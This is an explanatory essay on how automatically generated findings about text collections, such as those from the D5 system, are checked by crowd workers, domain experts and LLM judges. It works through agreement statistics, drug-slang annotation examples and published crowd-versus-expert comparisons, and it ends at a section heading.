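# Checking specialised claims with non-expert judges: crowd workers, domain experts and automatically generated findings

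## How people check a finding made by a machine

A doctor who wants to compare the side effects of two drugs can read what patients have written about each, form a hunch about how they differ, and count how often the reports support it. Software can now read the reports and generate the hypothesis. It takes the two collections and a statement of purpose, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B", and outputs a claim that a phrase, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", fits the reports on drug A more often. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the D5 system with this example, and later work on the task cites D5 as a forerunner.

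Somebody then has to check the claim by reading individual reports and judging whether each one mentions paranoia. Research teams often give this job to online crowd workers with no medical training. This may work well enough for paranoia. But if the phrase were "describes an anticholinergic effect", even a careful reader who did not know that dry mouth and blurred vision are anticholinergic effects would answer "no" to a report of both, and the count would be wrong.

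### The terms

A finding is a statement that an automated system produces about data, such as "reports on drug A mention feelings of paranoia more often than reports on drug B". It contains a predicate, which is a property that is true or false of a single text. For example, "mentions feelings of paranoia" is true of "I kept thinking the neighbours were filming me" and false of "slept badly, headache gone by noon". A single report can't show whether drug A's reports mention paranoia more often, so people judge whether the predicate is true of individual reports, and their judgements are then used to calculate whether it is true more often for drug A. A technical predicate is one that people cannot judge reliably without specialised knowledge, such as the anticholinergic one above.

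A crowd worker does short paid tasks through an online platform, usually without any check of subject knowledge, and may label airline reviews and patient reports in the same session. A domain expert has training or working experience in the subject of the claim, as a pharmacist has for side effects. An LLM judge is a large language model that labels texts instead of a person, for instance by answering yes or no to "does this report mention paranoia?". Scoring any of these judges requires a reference label, the answer that counts as correct, which experts usually set. For example, if a psychiatrist has marked a report "yes", a worker who answers "no" has made an error.

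Suppose a psychiatrist reads 100 reports and marks 20 of them as mentioning paranoia. If we treat the psychiatrist's marks as correct, the base rate, the share of texts for which the predicate is true, is 20%. A crowd worker reads the same 100 reports and marks 15 of those 20 as mentioning paranoia. The worker's sensitivity, the share of true cases that a judge catches, is 75%. The worker marks 72 of the other 80 as not mentioning it, so the worker's specificity, the share of false cases that a judge gets right, is 90%.

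The two readers agree on 87 reports out of 100, but part of that agreement would arise by luck, since most reports are negative. Kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The worker marked 23 of the 100 reports true, and the psychiatrist marked 20 true. If both had marked reports at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.77, or 66%, of them. They agreed on 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), about 0.62. A worker who marked every report false would agree with the psychiatrist on 80 reports but have a kappa of zero.

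### How D5 arrives at a finding

Zhong and colleagues collected 675 problems for their system, D5, each with a stated goal and two collections of text. Most come from social science, the humanities, machine learning and business. Ten concern health, including a comparison of doctors' notes on patients with and without a diagnosis of pneumonia. They split every collection into an exploration half and a validation half. D5 has access only to the exploration half, and they hold back the validation half until people check the output, so that a pattern peculiar to the first batch of texts is not mistaken for a general one.

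The first stage proposes predicates. A classifier picks the texts most typical of each collection. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, receives up to 25 of these texts from each collection, along with the goal and a request to list differences. This repeats with other samples until there are 60 candidate predicates. An extra step removes comparatives, because a comparison between collections cannot be true or false of a single text. For example, "is more likely to include slang" becomes "includes slang".

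A second model, Google's open language model Flan-T5, then filters the candidates by rating whether each predicate holds for each text. The system averages the ratings for each collection, compares the two averages and discards any candidate whose difference has a p-value above 0.001. Filtering improved the results in a test on pairs of artificial collections with one relevant difference planted in each pair. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the filter's top candidate matched the planted difference 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a candidate drawn at random.

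People come in at the third stage, where the measure is validity:

V(h) = mean of T(h, x) over the texts x in A − mean of T(h, x) over the texts x in B

Here h is the predicate, x is a single text, and T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of x. If every T were 0 or 1, V would be the difference between the shares of texts in the two collections for which h is true. For example, if 30% of the reports on drug A and 10% of those on drug B mentioned paranoia, V would be 0.20. D5 also allows values of T between 0 and 1, so its V is a difference in average certainty, and a V of 0.16 does not translate directly into sixteen more reports in every hundred. Reading whole collections would have been impractical, so the authors drew fewer than 200 validation texts per finding and tested whether V was above zero.

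### What the crowd workers did

To estimate T, Zhong and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three workers read each text with its predicate and chose one of six answers. "Certainly yes" counted as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75, "neutral" as 0.5, "likely no" as 0.25 and "certainly no" as 0. The sixth answer, "confusing/cannot be decided", counted as two scores of 0.5, because they wanted it to weigh more than "neutral". If two workers answer "certainly yes" and the third finds the item confusing, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.75, compared with 0.83 if the third had answered "neutral". This rule pulls V towards zero when workers find a predicate confusing for texts from both collections.

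Workers had to live in the United States and pass an eight-question entry test with at most one mistake. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had read the instructions, so the test screened for attention, not subject knowledge. Workers earned about $12 an hour. The instructions also warned against the common mistake of accepting a text that satisfies only a related property. For example, "The airline staff was really nice! Enjoyable flight" does not mention a good breakfast, even though the passenger sounds happy.

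The worked example for the answer "confusing" was the malformed property "is better than group B", which teaches workers to choose that answer when a question makes no sense. A question with an unfamiliar drug name still makes sense, so a worker who doesn't recognise the name may answer "certainly no" instead.

The protocol takes the workers' average as its estimate of T and has no reference label to compare it with, so D5's data cannot yield a sensitivity or a specificity for the workers. A year earlier, the same group (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) had defined the truth of a description as what humans consider true, in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, and in practice took the majority vote of crowd workers. They noted that a phrase has no single canonical reading, and cited research in which people from different social backgrounds disagreed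 on whether a sentence was offensive. That difficulty arises with words everyone knows, and a technical predicate adds another, because its specialists may share a settled meaning that the voters have never learned.

In the same 2022 paper, crowd workers' answers gave the system's descriptions of ten text clusters an average score of 0.80, against 0.77 for an expert's. The word "expert" needs qualifying here, because this person was one of the paper's authors and had read 20 samples from each cluster.

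### Which findings they checked

D5 produced 3,296 findings on the 675 problems. Zhong and colleagues could not afford to check them all, so they picked 21 by hand. They looked for findings that they had rated fully relevant to the goal, that represented likely uses, that crowd workers could judge without expert knowledge, and that would probably reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. Checking the 21 cost about $1,500, or about $70 each. At that rate, checking the full list would have cost about $235,000. The actual cost would probably have been higher, because they had chosen findings that needed few texts.

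They kept 13 of the 21 findings using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a p-value cutoff to hold the expected share of false findings among those kept below a chosen level, here 10%. The weakest of the 13 has a p-value of 0.07. The procedure's usual formula gives a cutoff of 0.062 for the thirteenth of 21 findings, so they should probably have dropped it too. Six of the 13 appear below, with the crowd's V and the filter model's estimate, V′.

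| Predicate | Where it is more frequent | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions lack of legroom" | Reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, against Air Canada | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| "refers to illegal immigrants as criminals" | Trump's speeches on immigrants, against Obama's | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| "mentions children or family" | Happy moments that women reported, against men's | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| "references violence or aggression" | Song lyrics of the 1980s, against the 1970s | 0.06 | 0.17 |
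| "discusses coronavirus-related topics" | News headlines of 2020, against 2019 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| "mention disasters and crimes" | News headlines of 2010, against 2014 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Any adult reader can judge these and the other seven. The coronavirus headlines are the closest the list comes to medicine. Before any worker saw a text, the authors excluded findings that require expert knowledge, so the published values of V provide no information about technical predicates. The figure of 13 out of 21 also can't be used to estimate how many of the 3,296 are true, since the authors picked the 21 partly because they looked promising.

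### A filter that imitates the crowd

The remaining findings depend on the filter model alone, so its training matters. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 on 3,138 pairs of a predicate and a text, each labelled with crowd workers' average rating, so that the model would reproduce the ratings workers would give. For each problem, they used a version trained only on pairs from other problems.

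Across the 13 findings, the system's V′ and the workers' V have a rank correlation of 0.71. The paper calls the signal "informative yet unreliable", which seems fair, because with 13 points a correlation of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. V′ also exceeds V in all 13 cases, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. The design favours this result, because the system computes V′ on the same half of the texts from which it drew the predicates, and hesitant answers from workers lower V.

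The correlation measures agreement with the crowd, not factual accuracy. If workers misread a drug name, a model trained on their ratings scores best by reproducing the error. The paper's description of the training pairs mentions no step that set technical predicates aside, so the filter may have learned such errors. D5 could then discard a sound technical finding before anyone sees it.

Zhong and colleagues give two examples of findings that non-experts cannot reliably judge. They write that it takes medical training to judge reliably whether someone's account of drug use "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms", and that only legal experts can reliably judge whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable". They conclude that domain experts must evaluate such findings and supervise the filter, and they concede that, outside machine learning, they lack research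 expertise in most of the fields their problems come from.

The paper reports no experiment comparing crowd workers with physicians on the same drug reports, or with lawyers on the same contracts. The warning is plausible, and for contracts hard to dispute, but the paper does not show how large the error is or which predicates it affects. The error might be small for LSD, a name most adults know.

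### What later systems use instead

D5 used GPT-3 and the original Flan-T5, which are now several generations old. Its task has since grown into a line of research that *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) groups under the name "hypothesis generation". D5 used a language model to screen findings and crowd workers to confirm them, whereas most of its successors use a language model for both steps.

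The shift to language models as judges began within the same group of authors. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) sorts a collection of texts into groups, each described by a predicate. A language model judges whether each text satisfies each predicate and is instructed to answer no when uncertain. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of judge in statistical models of clusters and of trends over time. The judge was Flan-T5 in the benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a large set of questions that users had put to ChatGPT. The benchmark measures whether the method recovers the topics the texts were already labelled with. The main text reports no check by crowd workers or experts of whether individual texts satisfy a predicate. The method also found that users preferred Claude 3 Opus to Llama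 3 70B on technical questions, and the maintainers of Chatbot Arena, the site that collected the votes, had reached a similar view by manual analysis. Their agreement supports the finding as a whole but does not test the model's judgements of individual texts.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an LLM judge scores each document 0 or 1 for the proposed property, and a difference counts as valid if it exceeds one percentage point. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert at analysing whether text has specific properties, but the step involves no other expertise. The prompt also asks for "NO" in case of doubt, whereas D5's protocol recorded doubt as a middling score. Under the newer rule, a zero can mean either that the judge did not recognise a term or that it confidently judged the term absent, and the output does not show which.

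*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests whether a description of how two language models' texts differ helps to sort those texts, instead of asking directly whether the description is correct. The system generates the description, and an automated "Discriminator" then receives it with one unseen text and returns a score from 0 to 100 for which model wrote the text. The description is accepted if the scores separate the two models' texts better than chance, after a correction for multiple tests. A description could pass this test and still be worded wrongly if whatever the Discriminator takes the words to mean happens to differ between the two models.

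Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, give this gap between a pattern and its wording a mathematical form. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each text through a few active features out of many, selects the features that predict some outcome, and has a language model put each feature into words. On headlines, congressional speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, against at most 24 for the methods they compared. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. The authors prove that S for the worded property differs from S for the underlying feature by at most

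δ = (1 − the smaller of recall and precision) / (the smaller share of texts that lack the property or the feature)

Precision is how often the feature is active when the property described in words is present, and recall is how often the property is present when the feature is active. If both reach 0.9 and the property is rare, the wording can change S by little more than 0.1. This bound depends on someone or something correctly labelling which texts have the property. If a judge misunderstands a technical phrase, the bound applies to the property as the judge understood it, which differs from what a physician would take the phrase to mean.

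*Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) presents a successor to D5 that requires human labelling. The researchers name D5 as the closest relative of their method, which they designed for randomised trials, including trials of a new drug whose effects patients describe in their own words. A language model proposes themes from one part of the data, and an expert then scores the other part on those themes before learning which group each text comes from. The researchers warn that the model may have found a pattern that does not recur in new data, and that its labels may not refer to the concepts they name. Fresh data addresses the first problem, but they argue that only human labelling addresses the second, because nobody can guarantee that a model scores the themes correctly. The design answers D5's warning, but the demonstration did not test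 it on medical text. It used abstracts of academic papers, which a member of the research team labelled.

Medical researchers working on related tasks have used experts, but usually to judge something other than single texts. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes differences between sets of chest X-rays. For its benchmark, a language model proposed 150 differences, and 57 remained after radiologists reviewed their clinical usefulness. The team determined what the X-rays showed from the accompanying radiology reports, which it matched using a keyword search and a smaller language model. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five senior medical reviewers examined 130 automatically detected patterns in how language models use patient evidence, without knowing which model each came from. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Before discussion,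 all five agreed on 77% of the items, and kappa, in its version for more than two judges, was 0.82. The reviewers judged whole patterns, so their verdicts do not show whether a machine or a crowd had read the individual cases correctly.

In *Revealing Treatment Non-Adherence Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Using Large Language Models* (2025), a language model searched the records of patients with high blood pressure for signs that they had not followed their treatment. Physicians labelled 100 cases independently of the model, 50 that it had marked as non-adherent and 50 as adherent, and agreed with it on 92. The paper gives precision and recall as 92% each, but the recall, or sensitivity, depends on the even split. If the model marked only one case in ten as non-adherent across the full set of records, the same error rates would mean that it caught about 56% of the true cases. Some disagreements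 were about clinical convention. When a patient's medication stopped during a hospital stay and resumed afterwards, the model recorded non-adherence, while the physicians considered the pause a temporary interruption.

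## Deciding which claims need an expert

A crowd worker checking the blood-pressure records might count a pause during a hospital stay as non-adherence, as the language model did. The worker might also miss a case because they didn't recognise a drug's brand name. A list of brand names would fix only the second problem, so before hiring experts it helps to work out what the judges don't know.

### What a text says and what is true

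Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Twitter Analysis of the Nonmedical Use and Side Effects of Methylphenidate*, paraphrase a tweet as "Seizures, hallucinations, paranoia is all Ritalin brought me". Ritalin is a brand of methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Anyone who reads English can judge whether the tweet mentions hallucinations. The drug sometimes causes them, but to judge whether it did here, a psychiatrist would want to know the writer's history, dose and other medicines, and the tweet gives none of these.

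D5's validity measure depends only on what the texts say. A worker who answers "no" because they doubt that Ritalin can cause hallucinations has answered the wrong question and lowered the count. Instructions should therefore tell judges to accept what the writer says. Often there is no alternative, because much of what people post on social media is impossible to verify (Carpenter and Altman, 2023, *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*).

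A correct count doesn't show why two collections differ. Reports on drug A might mention hallucinations more often because the drug causes them, because doctors prescribe it to patients who already have them, or because its users write longer reports. Zhong and colleagues found that women's happy moments mention family more often than men's, but they warn that women may simply mention people of all kinds more often. They add that workers who associate women with family might read family into the women's texts, creating the difference themselves. Hiding each text's source from the judges reduces that risk, although the wording may still reveal the source.

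### Four kinds of knowledge

Predicates about what a text says still differ in what a judge must know. The texts in this table are invented.

| What the judge must know | Predicate | Text | What can close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name or slang term | "mentions a benzodiazepine" | "Two bars and I slept through the alarm" | A glossary, if it lists the term |
| What a dose or route implies | "describes taking oxycodone other than as prescribed" | "Had nine of the 5 mg capsules by midnight" | A written rule in common cases, an expert in unusual ones |
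| A professional definition | "describes a relapse" | "Eleven months clean, then one pill on Saturday" | A written rule, with practice |
| Facts outside the text | "describes a side effect of the drug" | "Started Concerta in May, can't sleep since June" | An expert, who may need more than the text |

**Names and slang.** A glossary can tell the judge that "bars" are tablets of alprazolam, a benzodiazepine better known as Xanax. Song, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, distinguish slang with no everyday meaning, such as "fent" for fentanyl, from words like "speed" and "pot", which have one. A glossary entry is enough for "fent", but for "speed" the judge must also read the sentence. The same is true of "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on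 social media*, labelled all 492 tweets containing "fenty" in a one-month sample and found that only 6.7% were about opioids.

Glossaries also go out of date, as does experts' knowledge. Simpson, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Novel and Emerging Drug Terms Using Natural Language Processing*, asked drug researchers in Denver, Chicago and Philadelphia which words for marijuana were current in their communities, and collected 32. An automated search of one month's tweets then found 65, including 30 that the researchers hadn't listed. Spelling variants inflate these counts, but several of the new terms seemed to be only a month or two old. The team confirmed terms missing from official lists by looking them up in online dictionaries and drug forums, which a crowd worker could also do.

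Language models can lengthen a glossary quickly. Carpenter and Altman used GPT-3 to produce 269 synonyms and misspellings of alprazolam, 221 of them absent from an existing lexicon. A review, *Pharmacovigilance in the digital age*, cautions that such lists tend to cover few drugs and often lack thorough evaluation. *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand* added new slang and emoji to its list during preliminary screening, once team members had verified them. Adding verified terms in this way seems a sensible default for any check that depends on names.

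*Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) sorts Reddit posts by the writer's stage of opioid use. Its example of medical use is a patient prescribed one or two 5 mg oxycodone tablets at a time after a tooth extraction. Its example of misuse is someone who had snorted a slow-release tablet and later took nine 5 mg capsules over a couple of hours. The quoted parts of that post don't use the word "misuse", so the reader has to infer it from the amount and how the drug was taken.

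A rule can supply much of the knowledge that non-expert judges lack. For example, it can count snorting a tablet, or taking any single dose above a stated amount, as misuse. The dose rule fails for a patient with long-standing cancer pain, whose doctor may have prescribed 45 mg. An expert would recognise that possibility but might still need to see the prescription.

Some everyday words have a narrower or wider meaning in a profession. Drug-safety work, for example, can count a medicine's lack of effect as an adverse event. *An Exploration of Social Circles and Prescription Drug Abuse Through Twitter* distinguishes abuse (taking a drug for an effect such as getting high) from misuse (which includes raising the dose to make the drug work better). It then treats both as abuse, so its judges don't have to guess at motives.

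Other boundaries are conventions that even a pharmacist could not guess. *The Adverse Effects and Nonmedical Use of Methylphenidate* (Shin, Yuniar and colleagues, 2023) classed taking methylphenidate with alcohol as "coingestion" and taking it with cocaine or marijuana as "drug abuse". Annotators can learn that rule from one written sentence. The study's annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 and discussed the remaining disagreements with clinical pharmacists.

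Written guidelines don't always enable crowd workers to match experts. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs with substance-use researchers and included definitions, keywords, sample posts and answers to common questions. Even so, only 10 of 85 crowd workers scored above 60% against the experts' labels. This was partly because the categories were hard to apply, as four experts who labelled the same posts reached a kappa of only 0.46. The experts and the workers who qualified disagreed most often about whether a post showed addiction or recovery. People in recovery often write about wanting opioids or about their past addiction, so defining each stage doesn't settle how to label every post.

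Some claims depend on facts outside the text. Kim and colleagues' annotators often could not tell from a single tweet whether someone was using methylphenidate medically, so they looked through the writer's earlier tweets for a diagnosis that called for the drug. Psychiatrists resolved disagreements. A classifier that had only the single tweet found just 39% of the cases of nonmedical use, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the missing history. A psychiatrist with only that tweet would face the same difficulty, so such cases first need more information, which the expert can then weigh.

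Sometimes it is easier to change the predicate. A lay judge can usually judge whether "describes taking Ritalin to study" applies, because it requires no diagnosis. The resulting finding is weaker, since some people who take Ritalin to study have a prescription.

### The psychedelics example, text by text

Whether D5's example "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms" really takes medical training to judge depends on the text:

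- "Took LSD at a festival" is easy, since the predicate itself names LSD.
- "Acid kept me up all night" could refer to LSD or to heartburn. Most adults know both meanings and would look for clues in the next sentence.
- "20 mg of 4-AcO-DMT on an empty stomach" names a synthetic relative of the active compound in magic mushrooms. A glossary or a quick search would help a worker who doesn't recognise it.
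- "Took molly with friends" first requires knowing that molly is MDMA. The judge then needs a ruling on whether MDMA counts, because some definitions of "psychedelic" include it and others don't.
- "The carpet was breathing and the songs had colours" names no drug. Someone who knows these drugs would suspect a psychedelic, but other substances can have similar effects. The project must also decide whether describing an effect counts as mentioning a drug.

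Only the last text clearly needs an expert, and the expert's answer would still be a probability. Medical training may not be the most useful background, since a regular reader of drug forums might recognise more of the names than a hospital doctor. Zhong and colleagues' warning is therefore right for some texts, and its importance depends on how common they are in the collection.

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether four language models could tell from context that a tweet was about opioids when the drug's name was disguised. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same slang words in other senses, and replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon character. On average, the models identified 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids, so nearly all their errors were misses. The experiment did not test people, but a lay judge who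 meets an unfamiliar drug name has a similar problem and may well miss relevant claims too.

In medical writing, too, some texts are harder to label than others. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) trained models to predict how hard each sentence would be to label, and the predictions correlated with measured difficulty at above 0.45 in almost every test. Labelling a whole predicate "technical" and sending every text to an expert would therefore waste expert time on the sentences that name LSD.

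### Turning expert knowledge into rules

O'Connor, Sarker and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Reproducible Research for Characterizing Nonmedical Use of Medications Through Data Annotation*, show how far written rules can go. With advice from a toxicologist, they chose 20 medicines that people often abuse, including oxycodone, alprazolam and the stimulant Adderall. They collected more than a million tweets that named one and labelled 16,443 of them. Each tweet went into one of four classes:

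- potential abuse or misuse (16% of the final set)
- consumption with no sign of abuse (28%)
- mention only, such as news, jokes and song lyrics (52%)
- unrelated, such as a person who shares the drug's name (4%)

Four annotators began with definitions and examples of these classes, and their kappa in the first round was 0.569. Four times, on the same set of tweets, they noted which tweets they found hard, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. The main addition was a list of "identifying markers", concrete signs that a tweet belongs in a class. Markers of abuse include taking more than the prescribed dose, taking the drug to get high, combining it with alcohol or other drugs, and taking it by a route associated with abuse. A marker of ordinary consumption is wanting the drug for a condition it is meant to treat.

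With the markers, a reader looks for particular statements instead of judging someone's relationship with a drug. The markers also settle cases on which sensible readers would disagree. One person tweeted about accidentally taking a double dose of Vyvanse, a stimulant, and "bouncing". The team classed the tweet as abuse because the writer described sensations from the extra dose, though many people would not call an accident abuse. Another writer professed to love Vyvanse and want to marry it. The team classed this as consumption because enthusiasm alone is not a sign of abuse.

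The final kappa was 0.86, which the authors describe as a combined average, though the simple mean of the paper's three pairwise values is 0.82. Either figure is a large improvement on 0.569, but the rules may not account for all of it. The annotators also gained practice and spent four rounds talking to each other, and the later figures come from a much larger set of tweets. After examining the remaining disagreements, the authors concluded that people were interpreting the tweets differently, rather than the guidelines, and that revising the guidelines further was unlikely to help.

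Two of the four annotators had written the guidelines, and the other two had done similar annotation before. The paper calls the second pair "expert annotators", referring to their labelling experience rather than a clinical qualification. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multi-Class and Multi-Label Detection of Drug Use* (2025) uses "expert" similarly, for three doctoral students in computer science who labelled posts for drug use and overdose symptoms. Experience with the task may therefore matter as much as a clinical qualification.

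O'Connor and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because they did not compare clinicians or novices on the same tweets. The two experienced annotators agreed with each other least (kappa 0.68), while one of the guideline authors reached 0.82 with one of them and 0.95 with the other. Perhaps writing the guidelines helps more than having labelled other data, but three people are too few to tell.

Annotators can also agree on labels that are wrong. If they all faithfully follow a rule that a toxicologist would reject, they will make the same mistakes and still have a high kappa. The rule on accidental double doses suits a project meant to catch every improper use, but it would be wrong for one meant to count people who take drugs to get high. The team collected tweets using generic names, brand names and their misspellings, but not street names, so annotators had little need for guidance on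 unfamiliar slang.

### Running a pilot

Sorting predicates by the knowledge they need predicts where lay judges will fail, and a pilot tests that prediction. At least two domain experts independently label a sample of texts, then settle their differences to produce the reference labels. Lay judges then label the same texts, using the same instructions as in the real check and without seeing the experts' answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the lay judges' sensitivity and specificity.

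The size of the sample depends mostly on how many true cases it contains. Suppose the experts mark 50 texts as true and the lay judges catch 30 of them. Sensitivity is 0.6, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The lay judges might therefore be catching from 46% to 74% of the true cases. This range is narrow enough to show that they miss many of them, but too wide to correct a count precisely. Halving the margin of error would take about 200 true cases.

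Finding 50 true cases can mean reading a great many texts, as this table shows for random samples.

| Base rate | Example | Texts needed for about 50 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The paranoia reports in the earlier worked example | 250 |
| 5.2% | Nonmedical use in Kim and colleagues' labelled tweets | 960 |
| 1.4% | Nonmedical use in Shin and colleagues' posts | 3,600 |
| 1% | A rare predicate | 5,000 |

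The two methylphenidate samples contain only posts that name the drug, so the rate among posts in general would be far lower. At half a minute per text, an expert would take about 42 hours to read 5,000 texts. Yang and colleagues paid their experts, who were postdoctoral researchers and advanced doctoral students, $20 an hour. At that rate, the reading would cost about $830, though practising physicians would probably charge much more. Measuring specificity requires no extra reading, since 4,950 false cases are enough to estimate it to within about a percentage point.

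Searching for texts that contain known drug names can save money, but it leaves out the unfamiliar terms that lay judges also miss. If 60 of 100 true cases use a familiar name and 40 use an obscure one, and lay judges catch 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, their sensitivity is 62%. A pilot that draws only on familiar names would give an estimate of 90%.

Keyword choice also changes the subject matter. *Results and Methodological Implications of the Digital Epidemiology of Prescription Drug References* compared about 263,000 tweets that used brand names, such as OxyContin, with about 204,000 that used street names, such as "oxys". Topics in the brand-name tweets often involved political arguments about crime and the border. Lay judges who do well on those tweets may do worse on accounts of drug use.

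A mixed sample is a reasonable compromise. Carpenter and colleagues had too many tweets containing "lean", which can mean a codeine drink, to label by hand. One of them labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related or unsure, and a random 2.25% of those it had marked as unrelated. In a pilot with this design, each true case in the 2.25% sample would stand for about 44 in the full set. The estimate would not be biased against unfamiliar terms, but it would be imprecise, because each additional case found in that sample would add about 44 to the total.

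If the finding compares two collections, the pilot should score lay judges separately on each, since the obscure names may be concentrated in one of them. This doubles the number of true cases needed. Reading the texts that lay judges got wrong can also help. If most errors involve unknown names, a glossary may be enough, and if they involve doses or definitions, a written rule may help. The revised instructions then need testing on new texts, because judges who have discussed the first set may remember the answers.

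## How crowds have done at reading medical and drug-use text

Several teams have published comparisons of how crowd workers and trained readers label the same medical or drug-use texts. In nearly all of them, the judges had to say what a text states, as in D5, not whether it was true. Most date from 2015 to 2020, before workers could paste a question into a chatbot. The crowds' agreement with the trained readers ranged from half of the items to more than nine in ten, but these percentages depend heavily on how many true cases the texts contained.

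### A 92% match with drug-safety experts

The largest of these comparisons is one of the most favourable to crowds. *Developing Crowdsourced Training Data Sets for Pharmacovigilance Intelligent Automation* (Gartland, Bate and colleagues, 2020) tested whether crowds could label social media posts for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm once they are on sale. Thirteen safety physicians and scientists at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline first read 15,490 Facebook and Twitter posts mentioning any of 15 drugs. For each post they recorded 22 things, such as whether it described an adverse event, gave a dose or mentioned pregnancy.

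Workers on Mechanical Turk then answered the same 22 questions, in plain language, about random samples of the posts. Twenty-one were yes/no questions, such as "Is illicit drug use mentioned within the post?", and one asked who was posting, such as a patient, a relative or a healthcare provider. In the first phase, the team published 500 posts in three batches at different rates of pay and took a majority vote of three workers on each post. The crowd's answers matched the experts' 92.8% of the time. In the second phase, which covered 5,000 posts, only one worker read each post, and the answers matched 91.8% of the time.

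These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the right answer to most of the questions was nearly always "no". The table shows eight of the yes/no questions from the first phase. The last column is 1,500 minus the number of "yes" answers from the experts.

| What the question asked about | Experts' "yes" answers, out of 1,500 | Crowd matched | "No" every time would match |
|---|---|---|---|
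| What the drug was taken for | 639 | 1,265 | 861 |
| An adverse event | 474 | 1,237 | 1,026 |
| The drug's formulation | 375 | 1,238 | 1,125 |
| Other medicines taken | 291 | 1,355 | 1,209 |
| Smoking | 54 | 1,464 | 1,446 |
| A complaint about the product | 45 | 1,436 | 1,455 |
| Illicit drug use | 12 | 1,490 | 1,488 |
| Drug abuse | 12 | 1,484 | 1,488 |

Every count of "yes" answers is a multiple of three, which is what would happen if the team had counted the experts' labels for the same 500 posts once per batch. The 12 cases of drug abuse are therefore probably four posts, each counted three times.

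On drug abuse, the crowd matched the experts in 98.9% of cases, but a worker who answered "no" without reading anything would have done slightly better. The paper does not break down the crowd's 16 errors on this question, though the totals limit what they can have been. If the crowd caught t of the 12 true cases, it missed 12 − t, and the remaining 4 + t errors were false alarms. The share of its "yes" answers that were right is then

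t / (2t + 4)

This share rises with t, from zero if the crowd caught none of the 12 to 12/28, or 43%, if it caught them all. The published totals fit both cases equally well.

Across all 21 yes/no questions, the crowd matched the experts 93.8% of the time, while always answering "no" would have matched them 90.5% of the time. The crowd did better than always answering "no" on 13 questions, equally well on two and worse on six.

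The crowd did much better on common predicates. It made 235 errors about what the drug was taken for. Even if all of them were misses, the crowd caught 404 of the 639 true cases, or 63%, and it caught more if some were false alarms. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 45% for adverse events, and no useful minimum for drug abuse, where there were more errors than true cases.

The second phase allows a rough estimate of both error rates. Gartland and colleagues report 3,665 false positives and 3,824 false negatives across the yes/no questions, but not the number of true cases. If the experts answered "yes" 9.5% of the time, as in the first phase, there were about 9,960 true cases among 105,000 answers. The crowd's sensitivity would then be about 0.62, its specificity 0.96 and its kappa 0.58. It would have missed nearly four in ten true cases while matching the experts on more than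 nine in ten answers.

The crowd again seems to have been worse at identifying drug abuse than its percentage agreement with the experts suggests. The two groups differed on 109 of the 5,000 posts. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts more often unless at least 2.2% of the posts described abuse, and in the first phase 0.8% did.

Some of these errors may be the experts' own. They spent 333 hours on the 15,490 posts, about 1.3 minutes per post, which suggests that only one expert read each post. The paper gives no figure for how often two experts would have agreed.

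The researchers' case for crowdsourcing is reasonable for their purpose, which was to train software to process safety reports. That takes many labelled examples, and new ones whenever medicines or platforms change. The experts took five months to label their posts. At the pace of the second phase, the crowd would have needed less than a week, about 5% of the calendar time, though this doesn't compare hours of work. Experts could then correct the crowd's labels, which the researchers expect to take much less time than labelling everything themselves.

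They also argue that most people who post on social media have no medical training, so lay workers resemble the people whose posts they read. This is convincing for a post about headaches, but less so for one written in drug-forum slang. They limit their claim to basic questions and say that using lay workers to judge causality or drug interactions remains untested.

### Misses and false alarms

An accuracy figure does not show whether judges say "yes" too rarely or too often, and crowds have done both.

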